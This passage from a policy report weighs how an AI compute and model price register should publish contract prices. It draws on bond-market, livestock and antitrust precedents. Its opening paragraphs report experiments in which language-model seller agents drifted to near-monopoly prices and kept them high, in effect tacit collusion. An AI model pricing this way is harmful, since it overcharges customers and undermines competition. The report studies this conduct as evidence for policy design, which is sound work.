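In most of the GPT runs, prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away, so the GPT result doesn't mean that customers got a good deal. Mixing models didn't reliably help either, since two Claude and two Gemini models together reached 92%.

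The high prices in Lee's study didn't depend on quick retaliation, although Stigler's argument suggests they would. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini models lowered their prices in the round after a rival undercut them only 22% of the time, and Claude models only 18%. DeepSeek models often charged slightly less than their rivals and earned more. But Lee used one set of instructions, one simulated market and the cheapest models available. The models could always see their rivals' prices, so the study can't show what would happen if those prices were hidden.

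In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), identical AI sellers that could see each other's prices charged about as much as a monopoly would. Hiding rivals' prices roughly halved the gap between the sellers' prices and the competitive level. Giving the sellers a summary of past rounds instead of the full record had a similar effect. Each version had only five runs, and results varied widely between runs.

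Hiding prices did less to lower them when the two sellers had different set-ups. With all prices visible, the market price in the final 100 rounds averaged 0.356, just below the maximum of 0.36. When one seller couldn't see the other's price, the average fell to 0.26, still about twice the top of the competitive range. That seller had worked out from its own sales that high prices were profitable. Each of these results comes from a single run, so the exact numbers mean little.

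Seeing rivals' prices doesn't always help sellers, though. Bichler and colleagues also tested conventional pricing algorithms, most of which ended up at competitive prices. Pairs that learned from each other's prices reached those prices within 10,000 rounds, while pairs that learned only from their own results typically took about 600,000.

Tadigotla's simulation comes closest to addressing how old published prices should be, but its sellers were simple trial-and-error algorithms, not language models. In each market, two sellers saw each other's price from one or four time steps earlier and could change their own every step or every third step. Tadigotla ran 60 markets under each of 16 sets of conditions, half of which included a sudden fall in costs.

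The main test was whether older information affected buyers differently when sellers could change prices less often. The estimated difference was almost exactly zero, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out a meaningful effect in either direction. Across the eight direct comparisons, older information left buyers slightly better off in four, slightly worse off in three and no different in one. When costs fell in the fastest market, the two sellers passed on only 56% and 44% of their savings to buyers.

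These results give no basis for choosing a publication delay of three months over twelve, because a time step in the simulation doesn't correspond to any real period. In all three studies, sellers also post one price for everyone in each round. That is much closer to list prices and hourly chip rentals, which rivals can already see, than to a contract that two companies negotiate for months.

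## How much to publish and when

A register can collect every contract without publishing them all. It can delay publishing prices, publish only averages, or show prices only to certain people. Each option gives rival sellers less information they can use, but most also make the register less useful to buyers.

### Five forms of release

In the invented compute contract from the sample records, a developer pays $3.33 per GPU-hour for 300 million hours. A register could release this contract in five ways.

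| Form of release | What the public would see | Purpose it serves best | Risk it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every contract at once | The seller, price and terms, soon after signing | Protecting public money | Rivals see each discount while they can still respond to it |
| Every contract after a delay | The same entry, a year or more later | Exposing unfair treatment | Buyers get old prices |
| Averages or ranges only | "Three-year H100 contracts: $3.10 to $3.80" | Helping buyers bargain | Sellers can work out one another's prices if few contribute |
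| Buyers only | Nothing, though registered buyers could look up prices | Helping buyers bargain | Prices leak to sellers |
| Regulators only | Nothing | Exposing unfair treatment and informing policy | Buyers learn nothing, and officials may not use the data |

The hospital database that Grennan and Swanson studied was close to a buyers-only register. Such a register suits AI less well because many of the buyers are also sellers. Google rents chips from SpaceX and rents out its own, so a register open to everyone who buys compute would be open to Google. The register could exclude any company that also sells compute, but it would still have hundreds of users. Any of them could show a competitor's price to a salesperson, since that is the register's purpose.

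A register open only to regulators avoids most of these problems, but it helps only if they use it. GSA's contracting officers had a database of federal purchases for years and almost never used it to negotiate. A law could require the agency that keeps the register to compare the prices affiliated and unaffiliated customers pay every year and publish its findings without naming the customers.

### How US bond prices became public

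Corporate bonds offer the best-measured example of publishing private prices. Dealers and customers mostly negotiate bond trades privately, and before 2002 a customer had little way of knowing what others had just paid. In July 2002 the dealers' self-regulatory body, now called FINRA, launched the Trade Reporting and Compliance Engine (TRACE). Dealers had to report every trade within 75 minutes, but FINRA at first published only some of them. *The Effects of Mandatory Transparency in Financial Market Design* (Asquith, Covert and Pathak, 2013) describes how FINRA expanded publication in stages.

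| Start | Bonds whose trades FINRA began to publish |
|---|---|
| July 2002 | Investment-grade issues of at least $1 billion, and 50 riskier "high-yield" bonds |
| March 2003 | Issues of at least $100 million rated A- or higher |
| October 2004 | 9,558 more bonds |
| February 2005 | 3,016 more, many of them high-yield and rarely traded |

Dealers objected most to the last stage. A dealer who has just bought a large block of a rarely traded bond has to resell it, and buyers who know what the dealer paid will offer less. FINRA therefore delayed publishing trades above $1 million in the least-traded bonds for two or four business days. It ended this delay in January 2006 and has since published trades as soon as it receives them.

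FINRA still hides the exact size of large trades at first. Under the caps listed in its *TRACE Reporting Timeframes*, an investment-grade trade above $5 million appears as "5MM+" and a high-yield trade above $1 million as "1MM+". FINRA originally released the full sizes after 18 months. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Change to Reduce the Delay Period* cut the wait to six months for corporate bonds. It explains that FINRA had chosen the longer delay because readers might use the data to identify traders' positions or strategies.

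TRACE's staged launch let Asquith and colleagues compare bonds whose prices had just become public with bonds whose prices were still hidden. They measured trading cost as the dealer's margin on buying a bond and selling it on. Publishing prices cut that cost by 18.5% per trade overall and by 22.9% for the last group of bonds. Customers and dealers together saved about $605 million a year. Customers still paid more to trade than dealers trading with each other did, and the two groups' costs fell by similar percentages, so TRACE didn't put customers on equal terms with dealers, as its supporters had hoped it would.

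It also didn't increase trading. The number of trades fell by 11.7% overall and by 71.1% in the last group, mostly because there were fewer trades below $100,000. Supporters had expected small investors to trade more. Total volume didn't change significantly. The 71.1% figure is somewhat doubtful, because the average trade in that group grew by only 4.3%, far too little to keep volume steady if most trades had disappeared.

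Other studies also found lower trading costs, but their findings on trading activity differ. *Market Transparency, Liquidity Externalities, and Institutional Trading Costs in Corporate Bonds* found that costs fell by about half for the first bonds in the system and by about 20% for bonds outside it, and that large dealers lost market share. *The Effects of Transparency on OTC Market making* (2021) found that dealers' average profits fell by about 24% while trading volume rose. According to *Transparency and the Corporate Bond Market*, the main complaint is that dealers became reluctant to hold bonds and stopped sharing their research. An AI seller that lost some margin might similarly cut back on free engineering help.

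The 20% fall in costs outside the system is encouraging for a register with a reporting threshold, since published prices may also help buyers whose contracts are too small to appear in it. But the bond results don't apply very well to AI. Bond customers trade often and can choose among many dealers, so they can use a price soon after it is published, whereas a developer may negotiate for compute once in several years, with three or four possible sellers.

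FINRA's method of introducing disclosure applies better to AI. FINRA collected all the prices from the first day but published them in stages, so researchers could compare published prices with unpublished ones. The Danish concrete data allowed no such comparison. An AI register could collect every large contract in confidence for a year, then start publishing prices for one type of chip and check whether those prices moved differently from the rest.

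TRACE's caps also suggest a useful compromise, publishing the price early and the exact quantity later. The invented contract could appear as "$3.33 per GPU-hour, more than 100 million hours". This would protect a developer's plans better than its identity, because few companies rent that much compute and news of the largest deals usually becomes public.

Britain has gone further in matching the delay to the trade. Bloomberg's *Bond Traders Find New Way to Get Early View* describes rules that took effect in December 2025, under which trades are published in real time, the next day, after two weeks or after three months, depending on their size and how often the bond trades. In the first weeks, the value of US bond trades in Britain published in real time rose from about $50 million to $1 billion a day, out of a daily total of $5 billion. Small trades also made up a larger share of activity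 in the least-traded bonds, which may mean dealers were avoiding large ones, though a few weeks of data isn't enough to tell.

Mondaq's *SEC Approves Expanded TRACE Indicator For Transactions Between Member Affiliates* reports that in July 2026 the SEC let FINRA leave more trades between affiliated dealers out of TRACE's published data. A trade qualifies when one of the dealers makes a matching trade with an outsider at the same price on the same day. FINRA still sees both trades. An AI register could likewise publish one price when a reseller passes a service on at cost. It shouldn't exempt Amazon's sales of compute to Anthropic, because no matching sale to an outsider reveals that price.

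### Livestock and the 3/70/20 rule

The US livestock market is closer to AI in one respect, because a few large meat packers dominate the buying of cattle, pigs and sheep from farmers. The Congressional Research Service's *Livestock Mandatory Reporting Act* explains that the packing industry became more concentrated during the 1990s. Packers bought fewer animals through open negotiation and more through private arrangements that didn't appear in the government's voluntary price reports. Congress passed a law in 1999 that made most reporting compulsory from 2001.

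US meatpacking plants must report livestock prices if they slaughter an average of at least 125,000 cattle or 100,000 pigs a year over five years. For a new plant, the US Department of Agriculture estimates future output from the plant's capacity. A price register could use the same method to cover a new neocloud before it has a full year of sales.

The law tells the department to publish the data while keeping two things confidential, which the U.S. Code's *General provisions* (2017) lists as the identity of the people involved, including the parties to a contract, and proprietary business information. The department does this with a test known as 3/70/20. The USDA's *Confidentiality Guidelines for the Livestock Mandatory Reporting Program* sets three conditions for a price report, all measured over the latest 60 days:

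1. At least three companies supply data at least half of the time.
2. No company supplies more than 70% of the data.
3. No company is the only source for more than 20% of the reports.

The USDA chose this test partly to publish more. Farm and Dairy's *USDA creates new guidelines for livestock reporting program* says the test would increase the number of reports available. Where a region has too few packers, the USDA can merge it with others, publish a national figure or use a rolling average. An AI register could similarly combine regions or contract lengths, but a buyer who wants a price for three-year contracts learns less from a figure that also includes one-month rentals.

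The programme shows that a government can collect and publish prices from a concentrated market for many years without naming the companies. It doesn't show that farmers got better prices as a result. A few packers might use the reports to keep the prices they pay low, whereas the risk with an AI register is that a few sellers might use it to keep their prices high.

### The antitrust rules on sharing prices

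Antitrust agencies have long worried about competitors exchanging prices, but for about 30 years the US agencies offered a safe harbour, under which they would not normally challenge an exchange that met certain conditions. According to WilmerHale's *To Share or Not to Share* (2023), an independent party had to run the exchange, and the data had to be more than three months old. Each statistic had to combine data from at least five contributors, none of which could account for more than 25% of it, and nobody should be able to tell whose prices were whose. The safe harbour began in health care, but the FTC said in 2014 that it applied generally.

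The Justice Department withdrew its policy on information sharing on 3 February 2023, according to O'Melveny's *DOJ Withdraws Longstanding Policy Statements on Information Sharing and Eliminates Safe Harbors* (2023). JD Supra reports that a senior department official argued that companies can now use algorithms to work out rivals' prices even from old data. The FTC later withdrew the policy too, and both agencies have also dropped their 2000 general guidelines on cooperation between competitors.

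In February 2026 the FTC and the Justice Department asked for views on new guidance, including on data sharing and algorithmic pricing, by 24 April according to DLA Piper (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the work as still under way in July, and the agencies appear not to have issued final replacement guidelines by early December. The European Union doesn't offer a fixed safe harbour either. Under its 2023 guidelines, the European Commission assesses each exchange on factors such as how sensitive, old and aggregated the data are, and whether the public can see them.

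These rules apply to companies that choose to share data. A company that reports prices because a law requires it isn't making an agreement with its competitors, so a compulsory register wouldn't need a safe harbour. A voluntary register would be more exposed to legal challenge, as would a price index built from sellers' private data. Even for a compulsory register, the cases are a useful guide to which details harm competition most.

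### Agri Stats and RealPage

Agri Stats collected prices, costs and output from the accounting systems of competing chicken, pork and turkey processors, audited them, and sold the results back to the processors. Its weekly sales reports used data six to 13 days old and showed each processor how its price for a product ranked against its rivals'. In the government's complaint, reproduced in the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), an executive at one pork company sums up the advice that came with the reports as "Just raise your price." Agri Stats refused to sell the same data to restaurants and grocers that asked for it.

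The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) cites its economist's estimate that processors were nearly twice as likely to raise a price the Agri Stats reports showed as low as to cut one they showed as high. The economist also estimated that after Agri Stats stopped its pork and turkey reports, pork prices fell by up to 14.7% and turkey prices by up to 13.6%. These are a plaintiff's figures, and because the case settled, no trial tested them. The reports stopped in late 2019, just before the pandemic disrupted the meat trade, which must have made the effect of stopping them harder to isolate.

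A federal court gave the Agri Stats settlement final approval in September, according to Clough's *DOJ Gets Final OK For Agri Stats Antitrust Settlement* (2026). The settlement includes no admission of wrongdoing. Agri Stats may no longer issue its sales reports. Its other statistics must use data at least 45 days old on average, and the main ones need at least three contributors, none with more than 70% of the data. WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026) notes that the company must also sell most of its reports to anyone who wants them, including companies that buy meat.

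A subsidiary of Agri Stats may keep publishing prices, because it combines them more heavily, doesn't identify contributors and lets buyers subscribe. Any new product category needs at least five processors, none with more than half the sales. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case* objects that the settlement still lets Agri Stats advise processors on how they compare with competitors. The Justice Department replies, in effect, that it has banned rankings and company-level data, but the group is right that processors can still compare themselves with an average.

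RealPage sold software that recommended rents to landlords, using private data from competing landlords. Dixon (2026) reports in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* that in May a judge approved RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department. RealPage admitted nothing, but it agreed to stop using unaffiliated landlords' data to calculate rents, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* covers the states' continuing case. Monterose (2026) reports in *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals* that renters' settlements with dozens of landlords won final approval in October.

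An AI register would differ from both schemes because buyers could see the data. That would address the Justice Department's objection to one-sidedness, but the register would still have three features that the department considers dangerous: sensitive price data, detail about individual contracts, and figures made reliable by audits. Publication could also weaken the kind of protection that the RealPage settlement gives renters. The settlement restricts the use of non-public data, so under a similar rule a cloud company could probably feed published contract prices into its own pricing software.

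### Three sellers and an average

Suppose a register published the average price that the three hyperscalers charge for renting a standard chip. In Synergy's older figures, Amazon had 31% of the cloud market, Microsoft 24% and Google 11%, or 66% together. If their sales of the chip are proportional to those shares, Amazon's weight in the average is 31 ÷ 66, or about 47%, Microsoft's is about 36% and Google's is about 17%.

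| Test | Number of sellers | Largest weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former US safe harbour | 3, needs 5 | 47%, limit 25% | Fails on both |
| Agri Stats subsidiary, new price categories | 3, needs 5 | 47%, limit 50% | Fails on number |
| Livestock rule | 3, needs 3 | 47%, limit 70% | Passes, if all three report often enough |

Adding sellers to the average would bring in enough of them, but Amazon would still carry too much weight. It had 31% of the market, so even an average of every cloud company in the world would have exceeded the 25% limit. In the third quarter of 2026 Amazon's share was 26%, still slightly too high.

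The register could instead give each of the five sellers an equal weight of 20%, but the average would then be less accurate. If the three hyperscalers charged $3 and Oracle and Alibaba charged $4, the equally weighted average would be $3.40, while weighting by their shares in late 2026 would give about $3.12. A buyer who saw the $3.40 figure might accept $3.30 without realising that most customers paid less.

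The livestock rule's time limits would also make it harder to publish reports on new contracts than on existing ones. The hyperscalers bill customers every month, so all three would have data on existing contracts, but they sign new ones less often. If only Microsoft signed a three-year contract for B200 chips in a 60-day period, a report on new contracts of that kind would have one source and would fail the rule.

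Averages protect nobody when there are only two contributors. Suppose Amazon sells 60 million GPU-hours and Microsoft sells 40 million, and the register publishes an average of $3.20. Microsoft knows that it charged $3.50 itself, so if it also knows the volumes, it can calculate Amazon's price:

($3.20 − 0.4 × $3.50) ÷ 0.6 = $3.00

With three contributors, Microsoft can't calculate Amazon's exact price, but it can get close. Suppose the weights are 47% for Amazon, 36% for Microsoft and 17% for Google, with the same average of $3.20 and the same Microsoft price of $3.50. If Microsoft is confident that Google charges between $2.50 and $4, it can work out that Amazon charges between about $2.68 and $3.22. The average passes the livestock rule's tests for number and weight, yet Microsoft can still use it to learn that Amazon charges less than Microsoft does.

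Comparing successive publications can reveal even more. If ten contracts of equal size average $3.50 and an eleventh lowers the average to $3.45, anyone can calculate that the new contract costs 11 × $3.45 − 10 × $3.50 = $2.95. Readers may then learn the buyer's name from a news story about the deal. Rounding makes the estimate much less precise. If the register rounds both averages to the nearest ten cents, each could be off by up to five cents, and the estimate could be off by about a dollar in either direction.

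Only Anthropic sets the price of Claude, so OpenAI could use an average price for one version to work out how much Anthropic discounts it, even with rounding and minimum sample sizes. A register could instead publish a range of discounts across several developers, grouped by how much the customer spends. A hospital that spends $2 million a year could then see that similar customers get, say, 10% to 20% off, without OpenAI learning which developer gives 20%.

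Sellers may also try to distort a published average. Law360's *Egg Producers Settle Collusion Claims From DOJ, States* reports that in 2026 three egg companies settled claims that they had colluded to manipulate the benchmark used to price eggs.

### How long to wait

A delay makes the data less useful to both buyers and sellers. If the price of a model halves every six months, a figure published after 45 days is about 19% above the current price, and one published after three months is 41% above it. Discounts off list price stay useful for longer, because a buyer who learns that customers of its size got 30% off last year can still ask for 30% this year, even if the price has changed.

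Old prices in compute contracts, by contrast, can stay relevant for a long time. The Justice Department points out that data several months old may still be current if contracts are renewed only every six months or every year. A rival who learned the price three months into a three-year compute contract would know what the customer will pay for the remaining 33 months. The former safe harbour's three-month rule would therefore offer little protection.

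Publishing prices a fixed time after signing is more practical than waiting until a contract ends, which would be safer but would keep the prices in Anthropic's contract with Amazon secret until 2036. In the earlier model of tacit collusion, three sellers couldn't keep prices high if discounts stayed secret for nine months, so the delay for hyperscalers' contracts should be at least that long. The model is too simple to justify an exact figure, but a year is a reasonable starting point, and a regulator could shorten or lengthen it after seeing how prices respond. Regulators should get every contract immediately.

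The best form of release therefore depends on both the purpose and the market.

| Purpose | Market | Form of release |
|---|---|---|
| Exposing unfair treatment | Models and compute | Whole contracts to regulators at once, with published findings each year |
| Helping buyers bargain | Short, standard chip rentals | Rounded price ranges every quarter, from at least five equally weighted sellers |
| Helping buyers bargain | Large compute contracts | Each price after about a year, without names, exact quantities or delivery dates |
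| Helping buyers bargain | Frontier models | Ranges of discounts across several developers, grouped by customer spending |
| Helping buyers bargain | Open-weight models that many companies run | Each price at once, without the buyer's name |
| Informing regulators and researchers | Models and compute | Whole contracts, in confidence |
| Protecting public money | Government purchases | Supplier, price per unit and terms, at once |
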